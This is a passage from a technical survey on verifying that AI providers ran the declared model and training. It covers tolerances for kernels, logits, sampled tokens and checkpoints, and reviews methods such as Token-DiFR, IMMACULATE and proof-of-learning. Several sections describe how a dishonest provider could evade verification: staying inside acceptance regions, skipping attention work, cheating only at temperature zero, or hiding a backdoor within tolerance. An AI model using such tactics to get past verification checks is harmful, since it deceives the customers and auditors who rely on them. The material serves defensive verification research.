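Fixed tolerances performed worse than numoracle even after careful tuning. Among 400 tuned configurations for Liger-Kernel, those that rejected at most 1% of correct runs on every group of inputs caught at most 31 of its 53 faults, while numoracle caught 50. Shi then changed the inputs, for example by adding 1,000 to every value in a row, and one of the tuned tolerances rejected 30% of correct runs. Numoracle rejected none, but in 3.7% of runs with changed inputs it could not rule out an overflow and gave no verdict, so a verifier would need another check for those cases.

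Three of the eight faults that numoracle missed put a small constant in the wrong place in a normalization formula. This error changes the result by about one part in a million on ordinary rows, far less than a bf16 rounding, but by orders of magnitude on rows with a mean square near zero, where numoracle caught it every time. An auditor who can choose the inputs may therefore find faults that would not show up in a provider's normal traffic.

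The guarantee against false alarms depends on rounding errors averaging zero whatever the earlier errors were, which can fail when many inputs are identical. It also requires that approximate functions and tensor cores stay within their assumed error limits, that no value overflows, and that the small errors in numoracle's own 64-bit arithmetic stay within a fixed allowance. Users can drop the assumption about rounding errors by switching to worst-case bounds. In that mode numoracle caught somewhat fewer faulty runs, and its bounds for 8-bit and 4-bit matrix products were 2.2 to 2.8 times wider.

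Checking a kernel took a median of 83 times as long as running it, which would be too slow for a whole network but not for the single operator left at the end of a dispute. But the faults in Shi's study were programming errors, whereas a dishonest prover would design changes to stay inside the acceptance region.

### Measured or derived tolerances

The number format largely determines how much tighter a measured tolerance can be than a derived bound. When a kernel stores its output in 16 bits, the final rounding causes most of the error, so a derived bound is unlikely to be much too wide. In Shi's simulations of correct kernels, the worst element's error in a run was typically 97–99% of its bound for normalizations and activation functions, and 88% for matrix products. The bounds were much looser for 8-bit and 4-bit matrix products (22–27%) and for cross-entropy, the usual training loss of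 a language model (5%).

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) applies derived tolerances to language models in the formats providers use, bf16 and lower precision. The system lets a provider prove to customers, without revealing the weights, that it ran the declared model. It checks randomly chosen operations, each from the inputs that the provider recorded, so errors don't build up across layers. Tests on five models produced no false rejections in 1.85 million blocks of matrix products and 1.96 million rows from other operators. When Song simulated a provider that quantized every matrix product, operations accounting for 68% of the compute fell outside the tolerance.

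Song also measured how much work a provider could skip while staying within the tolerance. Attention gives most earlier tokens very little weight, and ignoring the least important ones changes the output by less than an honest rounding error. A provider who somehow knew which tokens to ignore could skip 12–15% of the computation for Qwen3-4B with a context of 4,000 tokens, and 34–55% with 16,000 to 32,000. If the provider also had to report the logarithm of the softmax's sum, these figures fell to 6–8% and 19–37%. Song argues that any tolerance that accepts honest rounding of the attention weights has to let a provider skip some work.

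Measured tolerances are least reliable on inputs unlike those in the calibration set. Shi tried Sarkar's rule on the three kernel libraries, and it rejected 31–41% of later correct runs, and at least 90% when rows had small statistics. Some of these false rejections came from PyTorch's inaccurate reference, but variants of the rule, including one with a 64-bit reference, still rejected 23–54%. TAO's thresholds should be more forgiving because they multiply the largest difference by 3, but its honest test inputs seem to have come from the same datasets as its calibration inputs.

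New hardware is a problem for both methods. Ge and colleagues require a new calibration for every GPU family, and require rechecking it whenever the GPU's training software changes. Yao and colleagues suggest listing the permitted configurations and treating harmless disputes over a new configuration as a reason to update the thresholds. Numoracle also needs calibrating on each new GPU or compiler version, but this takes less than a minute because it covers only the approximate functions and the way tensor cores add. A derived tolerance can also reject honest runs if a chip doesn't add numbers the way the model assumes, as nearly happened with the A100 before Shi revised the formula.

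The two methods also require trust in different things. Whoever measures TAO's thresholds can widen them, deliberately or by accident, because one unusual run raises the maximum for everyone. Others can repeat the measurements if they have the same GPUs. Catching small changes also depends on a committee with an honest majority. Anyone with an ordinary processor can recompute a derived tolerance, but must trust the reference program, the precision plan and the model of the hardware. While developing numoracle, Shi wrote a plan that described a bf16 product as fp32, and the tool rejected correct kernels until a review found the mistake.

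## Tolerances for logits and sampled tokens

Customers of a language model usually see only its tokens, and a rounding difference in the logits changes a token only where two candidates are nearly tied. If the model always picks the token with the highest logit, and rounding moves each logit by at most ε, the gap between the top two logits changes by at most 2ε. Every honest run therefore picks the same token when the original gap is larger than 2ε.

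### How often rounding changes a token

Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, measured how often this happens in five models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They ran each request in bf16 as part of a batch, always picking the token with the highest logit, and compared the tokens with those from batch-invariant kernels. They stopped counting at the first difference in each text. Between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens differed, with a rate of 0.48% for Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems.

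Most of the changes were swaps between close candidates. In four of the five models, the token from the other run was among the top two 94–99% of the time. Where the two runs of Llama-3.1-8B differed, an average of 2.13 tokens (including the top one) had logits within 0.25 of the highest, compared with 1.07 where they agreed. In the fifth model, a version of Qwen-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the other run's token was in the top two only 70% of the time. About 10% of the time it was outside the top 50, which is hard to explain as a near-tie.

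*Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026) describes a similar pattern in fp16, where the honest difference came from processing several tokens in one pass instead of one at a time. The runs diverged at 47 distinct points. The top two logits were exactly equal at 25 of these points and differed by at most 0.023 at the rest. Across all 30,000 positions, the median gap between the top two logits was 3.0, and only 1.1% of gaps were 0.023 or smaller.

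In bf16, a gap has to be much larger before it is safe. Chu and colleagues wanted to re-check only the tokens whose gap was below some threshold, and looked for the smallest threshold that made every text match the reference. Of the values they tried, Llama-3.2-1B needed 1.0 and the DeepSeek-trained model needed 16.0. Llama-3.1-8B needed 4.0, and 1.7% of its texts still differed at 2.0, even though the largest logit change on the calibration prompts was 0.91, which implies that a threshold of about 1.8 is enough. The 2ε rule can't fail, so the calibration prompts must have missed some larger changes. A verifier who sets a logit tolerance at the largest change in a small calibration set could also set it too low.

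### Why one token is weak evidence

A dishonest provider's tokens also match most of the time. Karvonen and colleagues compared the tokens a provider reported with the ones the verifier would have picked. For Llama-3.1-8B, about 99% matched when the provider was honest, and 92% matched when it had quantized the weights to 4 bits. A match is therefore almost equally likely from either provider, while a mismatch is about eight times as likely from the 4-bit model, though an honest provider also produces about one per hundred tokens.

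Over 300 tokens, the honest provider would average 3 mismatches and the 4-bit provider 24. If tokens were independent, the standard deviations would be about 1.7 and 4.7, so the two providers' mismatch counts would rarely overlap. Subtler changes take more tokens to detect. For example, models keep a cache of attention values for earlier tokens, and a provider can save memory by storing this cache in FP8. About 97% of tokens then match, which gives an average of 9 mismatches in 300 tokens, with a standard deviation of 3. The verifier might need 3,000 tokens to reliably tell that provider from an honest one, since the averages would then be 90 and 30 mismatches.

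Simply counting mismatches also treats a swap between two tied tokens the same as the choice of a token that was far behind.

### Token-DiFR: how far behind was the reported token?

Token-DiFR, the first of two methods from Karvonen and colleagues, measures that distance. It relies on the way most inference engines sample tokens. The engine first discards unlikely tokens. To each remaining logit ℓ_i it adds a random number g_i from the Gumbel distribution (98% of these lie between about −1.5 and 4.6), multiplied by the temperature T. It then picks the token with the highest total:

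z_i = ℓ_i + T · g_i.

This procedure picks each token with exactly the probability that softmax would give it. The random numbers come from a seed, so a verifier with the same seed can add the same numbers to its own logits. Only differences in the logits can then change the choice. The score of a reported token t is

s(t) = min(the highest z_i − z_t, Δ),

where Δ is a cap. The score is zero when the verifier would have picked the same token. If the verifier's own filter would have discarded the reported token, the score is Δ.

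Suppose only two tokens are left, A and B, and the temperature is 1. The table shows the verifier's totals with two different seeds.

| Token | Logit | Noise, first seed | Total | Noise, second seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20.00 | 0.30 | 20.30 | 0.30 | 20.30 |
| B | 19.00 | 1.25 | 20.25 | −0.50 | 18.50 |

With the first seed, the verifier picks A by a margin of 0.05. Suppose rounding on an honest provider's chip lowers A's logit by 0.04 and raises B's by 0.04. The provider's totals are then 20.26 for A and 20.29 for B, so it reports B and gets a score of 0.05. With the second seed, a provider who reports B gets a score of 1.80. Rounding could explain that score only if it changed the gap between the logits by 1.80.

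Without the seed, a verifier could not tell these cases apart, because B has a probability of 27% and is an unremarkable choice in both. The seed also makes it harder to evade detection by adjusting the temperature. When Karvonen and colleagues lowered a 4-bit model's temperature until its tokens had the same average log-probability as an honest provider's, a check on that average did little better than chance, but Token-DiFR still worked.

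The verifier averages the scores over a batch of tokens, and the cap keeps a few extreme scores from dominating the average. Suppose an honest provider has 10 mismatches in 1,000 tokens, each with a score of 0.05, plus one outlier with a score of 6. A dishonest provider has 80 mismatches in 1,000 tokens, each with a score of 0.5. Without a cap, the averages are 0.0065 and 0.04, a ratio of about 6. A cap of 0.12, the 99.9th percentile of honest scores for Llama-3.1-8B on an H200, lowers the averages to 0.0006 and 0.0096, a ratio of about 15. In the experiments, a well-chosen cap could reduce the number of tokens needed more than fivefold.

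To set the threshold, the verifier calculates the same average for many batches from honest runs and picks a value that few of them exceed. Only unusually high averages count against a provider, because an unusually low one can simply mean that the provider's hardware matches the verifier's.

### What the verifier needs to know

Token-DiFR adds no overhead for the provider, but the verifier needs the weights, the seed and the exact sampling procedure. At temperature zero, sampling is not random, so anyone with the weights can run the check without a seed. A dishonest provider could exploit this by using the declared model only for requests at temperature zero.

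In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies that sold access to Llama-3.1-8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each at temperature zero. Groq's score fell between those of the researchers' own bf16 run and their run with an FP8 cache, consistent with the near-bf16 service it advertised. Silicon Flow, which advertised FP8, scored close to the FP8 run. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra scored higher. However, Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference, so their high scores alone would be poor evidence of quantization.

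### Activation-DiFR: comparing compressed activations

A matching token doesn't reveal small errors in the logits, but the activations behind it do. In Activation-DiFR, the second method, the provider sends a random projection of each token's activations along with the text. The verifier applies the same projection to its own activations and measures the l2 distance between the two results. Every token then gives a graded measurement, so the verifier needs far fewer tokens. The verifier doesn't need the sampling seed, but the provider has to change its software to record the projections.

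The method can't show that the declared model generated the text. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, because a provider who generated the text with a cheaper model would still have to run the declared model to get valid activations. This reduces the incentive to cheat but may not eliminate it. Processing a finished text is faster than generating it, so a provider with a cheap enough substitute might still save money.

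### How many tokens each method needed

Karvonen and colleagues ran experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They ran each model in nine configurations: a bf16 reference on one H200, four honest variants and four altered ones. The honest variants used A100s, four GPUs instead of one, or different software. The altered ones used 4-bit weights, an FP8 cache, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or the wrong seed. They generated up to 512 tokens for each of 2,000 prompts and reported a total of about a million tokens per configuration, although their raw score tables list between 380,000 and 810,000.

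The paper states that over 98% of tokens match between provider and verifier. Every honest run of the two smaller models met this figure, with about 99% matching, but honest runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B ranged from 95% to 99.9%. Even with the wrong seed, 76–85% of tokens matched, because one token is often so much more likely than the rest that the random numbers don't affect the choice.

The main measure of detection is the AUC, the probability that a random batch from an altered run scores higher than a random honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The overall AUC includes thresholds that reject a large share of honest batches, so a second version uses only thresholds that reject fewer than 1% of them. The table gives both for Token-DiFR on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest model.

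| Tokens per batch | 4-bit weights: overall | 4-bit weights: under 1% false accusations | FP8 cache: overall | FP8 cache: under 1% false accusations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 | 0.832 | 0.537 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.922 | 0.587 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.718 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.930 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The claim that Token-DiFR detects 4-bit weights within 300 tokens is based on the overall AUC. A verifier who wants few false accusations should plan for closer to 1,000. Detecting an FP8 cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens on the two smaller models. Activation-DiFR needed far fewer tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it detected 4-bit weights from 2 tokens with an overall AUC of 0.9997 (0.985 at false accusation rates below 1%), and an FP8 cache from about 16.

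The overall AUC can also be misleading because, as Karvonen and colleagues warn, their classifiers can pick up hardware differences instead of tampering. The altered runs all used one H200, whereas the honest runs came from several set-ups. Activation-DiFR should not be able to detect a wrong seed, since the seed has no effect on how the model computes its activations from a given text. Yet its overall AUC for the wrong seed was 0.85 with a single token, while the stricter version was 0.51, about chance.

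The perfect scores at 10,000 tokens are based on few separate batches. Training the classifiers used half of the tokens, leaving about 300,000 per configuration for this model, or 30 separate batches of 10,000. The four honest configurations in the pool provide about 120 separate batches, too few to measure a false accusation rate of 1% with any precision.

### The honest implementation that didn't fit

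The choice of chip and software made almost no difference for the two smaller models, but honest runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B differed more. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. A rounding difference can change which experts the model picks, so the token passes through different weights. This might explain the larger differences, but Karvonen and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was the architecture or the software.

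The table shows this model's Token-DiFR scores before capping. All runs used the vLLM engine except one, which used Hugging Face's Transformers library with vLLM's sampling procedure added.

| Run | Mean score | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Matching tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, one H200 (reference) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 99.9% |
| Honest, four H200s | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 98% |
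| Honest, four A100s | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 98% |
| Honest, one A100 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 4.02 | 97% |
| Honest, Hugging Face on one H200 | 0.06 | 2.26 | 5.24 | 95% |
| Altered, FP8 cache | 0.02 | 0.52 | 1.80 | 96% |
| Altered, 4-bit weights | 0.05 | 1.35 | 3.07 | 93% |

When prover and verifier both used one H200 with vLLM, Token-DiFR detected every alteration within a few thousand tokens. Adding the other vLLM runs, on A100s and on several GPUs, to the honest pool hid the two smallest deviations: the temperature of 1.1 and a simulated bug that picked at random between the top two candidates for 1% of tokens. Averaging only the most extreme scores made the bug detectable again with 10,000 tokens. When the pool also included the Hugging Face run, even the FP8 cache became hard to distinguish from honest noise.

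Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face run out of their main results because its largest scores were on the same order as those of the FP8 cache, which they considered too large to accept as noise. They reported the full pool in an appendix and wrote that it is "ultimately up to the end user" whether to accept such differences.

The table makes the case look more awkward. The Hugging Face run's mean score was three times that of the FP8 cache and slightly above that of the 4-bit weights. The 4-bit run was still detectable in the full pool, probably because the verifier's filter would have discarded 1.1% of its tokens, against 0.24% for Hugging Face. The table's scores leave those tokens out. The rule was also applied unevenly, since the run on one A100 stayed in the pool even though it had the same mean score as the FP8 cache and higher 99th and 99.9th percentiles.

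### What entitles a verifier to leave it out?

The Hugging Face run used the declared weights, number format and sampling settings. If the specification lists only those, a provider who used that library complied with it, and the run belongs in the honest set. If the calibration excludes the run, such a provider is still honest but would repeatedly fail the check, and the reported rate of false accusations would not cover those failures.

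The size of the difference alone can't justify the exclusion. Token-DiFR measures distance from the verifier's own implementation, here vLLM on an H200, so a high score for Hugging Face doesn't show which of the two is less accurate. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), which compares inference engines by where their texts first diverge, uses Hugging Face's Transformers library as its reference. A verifier who made the same choice might have excluded vLLM. The library also isn't generally inaccurate, since its Token-DiFR scores for the two smaller models were no higher than vLLM's.

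Excluding an honest run because it makes fraud harder to detect is also poorly justified. A verifier who removes honest runs until the fraud stands out is choosing the honest set to get the result they want.

A tighter tolerance is most clearly justified when the provider and verifier have agreed on a specification in advance. If the specification names vLLM, a provider who uses another engine has departed from it, even if innocently, and the verifier can set the tolerance lower, perhaps even to zero. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical results from repeated runs on the same inputs once the chip model, the software versions, the quantization kernel and the number of GPUs sharing each layer were fixed. Under such an agreement, providers lose the freedom to choose their own software.

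A customer could also reasonably refuse an implementation for inaccuracy if its results are much further than the others' from a high-precision run of the same model, as long as the same limit applies to every implementation.

For everyday use, Karvonen and colleagues suggest a simpler method that avoids pooling. The verifier picks one reference implementation, makes a deliberate change to it, such as an FP8 cache or a temperature of 1.1, and tolerates anything that scores no higher than the changed version. This is easy to calibrate, but a failure shows only that the provider departed from the reference by more than the chosen change would, not that it broke its promise. Customers may still find this useful to know. If the chosen change is an FP8 cache, the method also lets through a provider who uses one.

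### One threshold for every model

Ong and colleagues use the same thresholds for all models, so they don't have to choose an honest pool for each one. For bf16, TOPLOC allows up to 38 mismatched exponents among the 128 largest activations, and a mean difference of 10 and a median difference of 8 in the fraction digits. The limit of 38 lies between the counts for the worst honest run and the mildest altered prompt.

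Ong and colleagues report 100% accuracy and no false accusations. But they chose the thresholds from the same error measurements that support this claim, so the result is weak evidence that the thresholds would work on new models or hardware. Karvonen and colleagues object that a single global threshold fails to detect small deviations such as quantization. Ong and colleagues partly concede this, noting that the margin between FP8 and bf16 is small and that the threshold may have to vary with the generated text. They did not test cache compression.

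The weakness lies mostly in TOPLOC's threshold. Karvonen and colleagues could detect an FP8 cache from TOPLOC's measurements by training a separate classifier on them for each model. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on matching H200s, this method needed 0.56 bytes per token to reach an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.28 for Activation-DiFR.

### Distances from a full-precision reference

*IMMACULATE* compares the provider's run with an fp32 run of the same model instead of with the verifier's own implementation. The fp32 run has to make the same choices of tokens and experts as the provider's run, so that a near-tie doesn't make the two runs diverge. To check that those choices were plausible, a separate measure finds the smallest total change to the reference scores that would have produced the provider's choice. For a single pick, this is the gap between the highest score and the chosen one, much like Token-DiFR's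 margin.

The method then calculates the total variation distance for each token, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. The table shows how many tokens had a distance above 0.1. The smaller substitutes were LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B.

| Model | Honest bf16 | FP8 | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 0.017% | 1.7% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17% | 4.8% | 28% |
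| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.074% | 5.5% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.0066% | 1.6% | not tested |

The honest share varies 26-fold between models, so a limit fitted to DeepSeek-V2-Lite could reject honest runs of Qwen3-32B. But given enough tokens, any limit between 0.17% and 1.6% would separate honest bf16 from FP8 for all four models. A global threshold can therefore work if the measure separates the two groups widely enough.

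A single request contains far fewer tokens, and a provider might cheat on only some requests. *IMMACULATE* flags a request if the share of its tokens with a distance above t1 exceeds t2. To choose the two limits, the provider runs both the honest model and the quantized version on a set of prompts. Among the pairs of limits that catch at least 5% of the quantized requests, the auditor picks the pair with the lowest estimated rate of false accusations. In tests on other prompts, these limits caught 1.3–10.3% of FP8 requests and 42–99% of requests to a smaller model.

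Such low detection rates can be enough over many audits. Suppose the auditor checks 3,000 requests a day and rejects the provider if more than three are flagged that day. A provider who cheats on a tenth of requests, each with a 1% chance of detection, gets three flags a day on average and exceeds the limit on about 35% of days. Its chance of staying within the limit every day for 30 days is about 2 in a million. If the auditor wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 honest requests, it rejects an honest provider on fewer than 1 day in 10 million.

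That last figure depends on a rate of 1 in 100,000 for flagging honest requests, which comes from extrapolating the tail with extreme-value theory, not from observation. The evaluation used 900 prompts per model and flagged no honest request, which is only enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%. If the true rate were 0.3%, an honest provider would get nine flags a day and fail on 98% of days.

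The honest runs also all used one type of GPU, with two GPUs per model and the vLLM engine, so they don't show how much the distances vary between chips or engines. The fp32 run takes 400 to 900 times as long as normal inference. It uses an ordinary processor with hardware protection so that the provider can prove the result without revealing its weights.

A full-precision reference could still help with the excluded implementation. Someone could run Qwen3-30B-A3B in fp32 and measure how far the outputs of vLLM and the Hugging Face library each are from it. This would show whether one is less accurate or both are about equally far from the reference in different directions. If they are about equally far, a verifier would have no numerical reason to exclude either, and could rule one out only by naming the other in the specification.

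## Tolerances for training steps and checkpoints

Training changes a model's weights at every step, and late steps can be a hundred times smaller than early ones. Suppose rounding leaves an honest re-run 10^-5 away from the reported weights after each step. That difference is 0.1% of an update that moves the weights by 10^-2, but 10% of one that moves them by 10^-4. A fixed tolerance of 10^-4 would hold the prover to within 1% of the larger update, but the prover could skip the smaller one entirely and still pass.

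### Why the honest difference changes

The simplest form of training multiplies the gradient by the learning rate η at each step and subtracts the result from the weights. Rounding makes the prover's and verifier's gradients differ, and multiplying by η scales that difference too. Both parties also round the new weights when they store them, which adds a second difference that depends on the size of the weights rather than the update.

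The table assumes a gradient of length 1, and that the two runs' gradients differ by 10^-4 and their stored weights by 10^-6. Rounding a million fp32 weights of about 0.02 independently in each run would produce roughly that difference in the weights.

| Learning rate | Length of update | Difference from gradients | Difference from storage | Total, as a share of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
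| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10^-5 | 10^-6 | 0.011% |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 10^-7 | 10^-6 | 0.11% |
| 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 10^-9 | 10^-6 | 10% |

Most training runs raise the learning rate during a short warm-up and then lower it gradually, so the relative error of an honest re-run tends to be largest near the end of training.

The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates, can enlarge the difference. Adam, a common optimizer, divides a running average of each gradient entry by the square root of a running average of its square. At the first step, this ratio is close to +1 or −1 for almost any entry, even a tiny one. Suppose an entry should be zero, but rounding makes it 10^-7 in one run and −10^-7 in the other. With a learning rate of 0.001 and Adam's usual settings, each run moves the weight by about 0.0009, in opposite directions. With plain gradient descent at the same learning rate, the two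 weights would differ by only 2 × 10^-10.

The running averages also affect later steps, so a checkpoint has to include them. With momentum of 0.9, for example, the optimizer adds 90% of its previous update to each new one. If the gradient has been steady for a while, a verifier who restarts from the right weights but with momentum set to zero will take a first step only a tenth as long as the prover's.

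### How a difference grows between checkpoints

Once two runs have slightly different weights, they compute slightly different gradients, even with perfect arithmetic. How much this matters depends on the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes as the weights move. In a direction with curvature h, a difference e_t between the runs becomes

e_(t+1) = (1 − ηh) · e_t + z_t,

where z_t is the new rounding difference at that step. If ηh is between 0 and 2, training shrinks the old difference. If h is negative, or ηh is above 2, the difference grows.

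Here q is the size of the factor 1 − ηh. The table gives the total difference as a multiple of one step's rounding difference. It covers the case when the factor is positive and every step adds the same amount in the same direction.

| q | After 1 step | After 50 steps | After 390 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 39 | 98 |
| 1.00 | 1 | 50 | 390 |
| 1.01 | 1 | 64 | 4,700 |
| 1.02 | 1 | 85 | 113,000 |

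The exact value of q makes little difference over 50 steps, but over 390 steps, raising q from 1.01 to 1.02 multiplies the result by 24. A verifier could therefore hardly predict the difference between honest runs from the rounding error of one step.

Real training doesn't follow this formula for long. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network partway through training, changed the copy's weights slightly, and trained both on the same data with deterministic arithmetic. The l2 distance between the two did not grow exponentially. For ResNet-20, an image classifier, the growth curves were nearly the same whatever the size of the initial change. So after a long segment, a rounding error and a small deliberate change might leave the weights about equally far from the re-run's.

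The timing of the change mattered much more. Kwok and colleagues measured the loss barrier, or how far the loss rises along the straight line between two sets of weights. Changing a single weight at the start of training reliably produced a barrier, which means the two networks had settled into different solutions. The same changes had much less effect just 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only changes as large as 10% of the network's initial scale produced any barrier. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) also reports substantial barriers from early changes of 10^-7, about the size of an fp32 rounding error in a number near 1.

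A verifier should therefore use shorter segments at the start of training, or calibrate those early segments separately. The training settings matter too. Kwok and colleagues found that a longer warm-up and larger batches made training more stable, while Adam and weight decay (which steadily shrinks the weights towards zero) made it less stable. Fine-tuning was usually more stable than training from scratch. But for the language models BERT and OLMo, longer pre-training sometimes made fine-tuning less stable, so a verifier can't assume that a model with long pre-training needs only a narrow tolerance.

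Hardware faults have a similar effect in language models. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) compares training on a healthy machine with training on machines that sometimes make undetected errors. On most of the faulty machines, the weights drifted away from the healthy machine's at similar rates, although the faults differed in frequency and severity. The researchers attribute the rate of drift mainly to the shape of the loss surface. The training loss stayed nearly identical, so a verifier who compared only losses would have seen almost no difference.

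### Proof-of-learning

Re-execution from checkpoints with a tolerance goes back to the proof-of-learning scheme that Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021. They wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a model, and to check the work of untrusted machines that share a training job. The prover saves the weights every k steps and records which examples it used, fingerprints of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. The verifier loads one saved set of weights, repeats the next k steps and measures the reproduction error,

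ε(t) = d(W_(t+k), W′_(t+k)),

where W_(t+k) are the reported weights and W′_(t+k) are the verifier's.

For an upper limit, Jia and colleagues train two models with the same architecture and data but different initial weights and a different order of examples. The distance between the finished models is the reference distance, d_ref. The tolerance must lie between the largest honest error and this distance:

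largest ε(t) < δ < d_ref.

In the ResNet-20 experiment described earlier, the largest l2 error was 0.001 of d_ref for single steps and 0.955 for the whole run. The run used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images, and lasted 200 epochs (passes through the data) of 390 steps each, or 78,000 steps in total. Deterministic operations reduced the whole-run error to 0.569 but lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, and they brought no such improvement for ResNet-50, a larger network. For ResNet-20, saving the weights once per epoch gave a lower error than deterministic operations, without slowing training.

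Jia and colleagues also varied the learning rate, using segments of 12 steps. The error rose sharply at a learning rate of 1 but changed little among the lower rates. Lower rates make the updates smaller, so an error that stays the same becomes a larger fraction of each update, as in the example with a constant 10^-5.

### Two weaknesses of the original threshold

The theory behind proof-of-learning treats the noise at every step as independent and identically distributed, which justifies a single tolerance for the whole run. Fang and colleagues call this an oversimplification and argue that the tolerance should depend on the current weights and settings.

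The ResNet-20 results are a rough test of the assumption. If independent errors of 0.001 simply added up over 78,000 steps, the total would be about 0.001 × √78,000, or 0.28. The measured error was 0.955, so training probably amplified the early differences. The single-step error is uncertain by as much as 0.001, but even an error of 0.002 per step would give a total of only 0.56.

The upper limit is also very loose. For ResNet-20, d_ref was 71.4 in l2 distance, so the single-step error of 0.001 corresponds to about 0.07. Any tolerance between 0.07 and 71.4 satisfies the rule. A tolerance of 7, for example, equals the combined length of 70 steps with a learning rate of 0.1 and a gradient of length 1. Fang and colleagues object to a later experiment that allowed a normalized error of 0.1 over 100 steps, because it lets the reported model differ by 10%.

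The reference distance is a poor guide to the size of honest noise. Srivastava and colleagues measured a distance of 1.1 when the GPU changed and 133 when the data order changed, so a tolerance halfway between them would be about 60 times the honest difference. When they compared the models' outputs instead, the two distances were closer together, at 0.26 and 5.3.

The reference distance suits an ownership dispute, which is about whether two models are related at all. But a model with a backdoor may be very closely related to the honest one, so to detect tampering, the verifier needs an upper limit on the tolerance based on tampered runs. That limit must be above the minimum tolerance that honest runs require.

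Jia and colleagues also suggest setting δ to the average length of a few gradient updates. This is closer to the scale of a training step, but it would let a prover skip any single step shorter than that average. They re-run only the largest updates in each epoch. A fixed tolerance works best on those updates because it is smallest relative to them, but the small updates go unchecked.

### A tolerance proportional to the update

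A relative tolerance avoids this by allowing a fixed fraction α of the update's length. Let g be the update that the verifier computes and g′ the one the prover reports, both from the same starting weights. The verifier accepts if

‖g − g′‖ ≤ α‖g‖.

For α below 1, this also limits the angle θ between the two updates. Draw a straight line from the starting weights through the tip of g′. The shortest distance from the tip of g to that line is ‖g‖ sin θ. The tip of g′ is on the line, so it can't be any closer:

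‖g‖ sin θ ≤ ‖g − g′‖ ≤ α‖g‖.

Dividing by ‖g‖ gives sin θ ≤ α. The angle must be less than 90°, because a reported update at right angles to g, or pointing backwards, would be at least ‖g‖ away from it. Therefore

θ ≤ arcsin(α).

A tolerance α of 1% limits the angle between the reported update and the verifier's to 0.6°, 10% to 5.7° and 50% to 30°. The reported update's length must also be within a fraction α of the verifier's.

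Fang and colleagues show in Lemma 3 that a suitable α exists for any desired angle. Their rule multiplies α by the length of the shorter update, which makes it stricter. The largest angle it allows between the two updates is 2·arcsin(α/2), which occurs when they have equal length. At α = 1, the value they tested, this is 60°. The rule also gives a tolerance of zero to a prover who reports no movement. If the verifier used only its own update's length, α = 1 would accept a prover who did nothing.

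Fang and colleagues trained a model with a learning rate 100 times lower than usual to check that the rule doesn't reject honest runs with small updates. All five runs passed. But α = 1 allows an error as large as the update itself, so the test doesn't show whether honest runs would pass with a tolerance tight enough to catch subtle changes.

A purely relative tolerance has the opposite problem to a fixed one. With constant noise of 10^-5, a 1% tolerance accepts an honest update of length 10^-2 and rejects one of length 10^-4. The verifier can add a fixed allowance a for the noise that doesn't shrink with the update:

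δ = a + α‖g‖.

With a = 3 × 10^-5 and α = 1%, the tolerance is 1.3% of the larger update and 31% of the smaller one. Both honest updates pass, but the prover can alter small updates by a much larger fraction of their size.

Longer segments may reduce that freedom. If 100 updates of length 10^-4 all point the same way, the weights move 10^-2. Independent rounding errors of 10^-5 per update grow tenfold, to 10^-4, so the relative error falls from 10% to 1%. But if the updates point in random directions, the movement also grows tenfold and the relative error stays at 10%. In either case, the relative error is larger if the curvature amplifies the rounding errors.

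### A tolerance set from the verifier's own run

In SciCheck, Nguyen and colleagues apply a relative tolerance to whole segments. Let w be the weights at the start of a segment, w′ the reported weights at its end, and ŵ the weights that the verifier reaches. The error is

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖.

The denominator comes from the verifier's own calculation, so the prover can't make its error look smaller by reporting a long movement. Before checking anyone, the verifier trains a reference model with the same settings and re-runs segments of that training. It then sets

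δ = max(10 × its own largest error, 0.0001).

The experiments covered three small networks: a classifier of particle-physics data, a convolutional network (CNN) that distinguishes cats from dogs, and an autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct images of digits. Each had about 100,000 to 500,000 weights and trained for 25 epochs with Adam. There were 27 verifiers, nine for each type of network, and each checked 15 honest and 45 dishonest runs, for a total of 1,620.

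The earlier tolerances of 0.05 to 0.84 are for the CNN, whose convolutions don't give identical results every time on a GPU. Dividing them by ten gives largest honest errors between 0.5% and 8.4% of a segment's movement, a 17-fold range for networks of one type. By the arcsine rule, the angle between the reported and recomputed movements can be at most 3° under the strictest tolerance and 57° under the loosest.

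Re-execution rejected 3% of honest CNN runs, and adding a separate check of gradient statistics raised this to 4.4%. No honest run of the other two networks failed. Three of the runs that re-execution wrongly rejected were of CNNs with 300,000 weights. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated those runs with the same seeds but new verifiers, re-execution rejected none of them, so whether an honest prover passed depended partly on the verifier.

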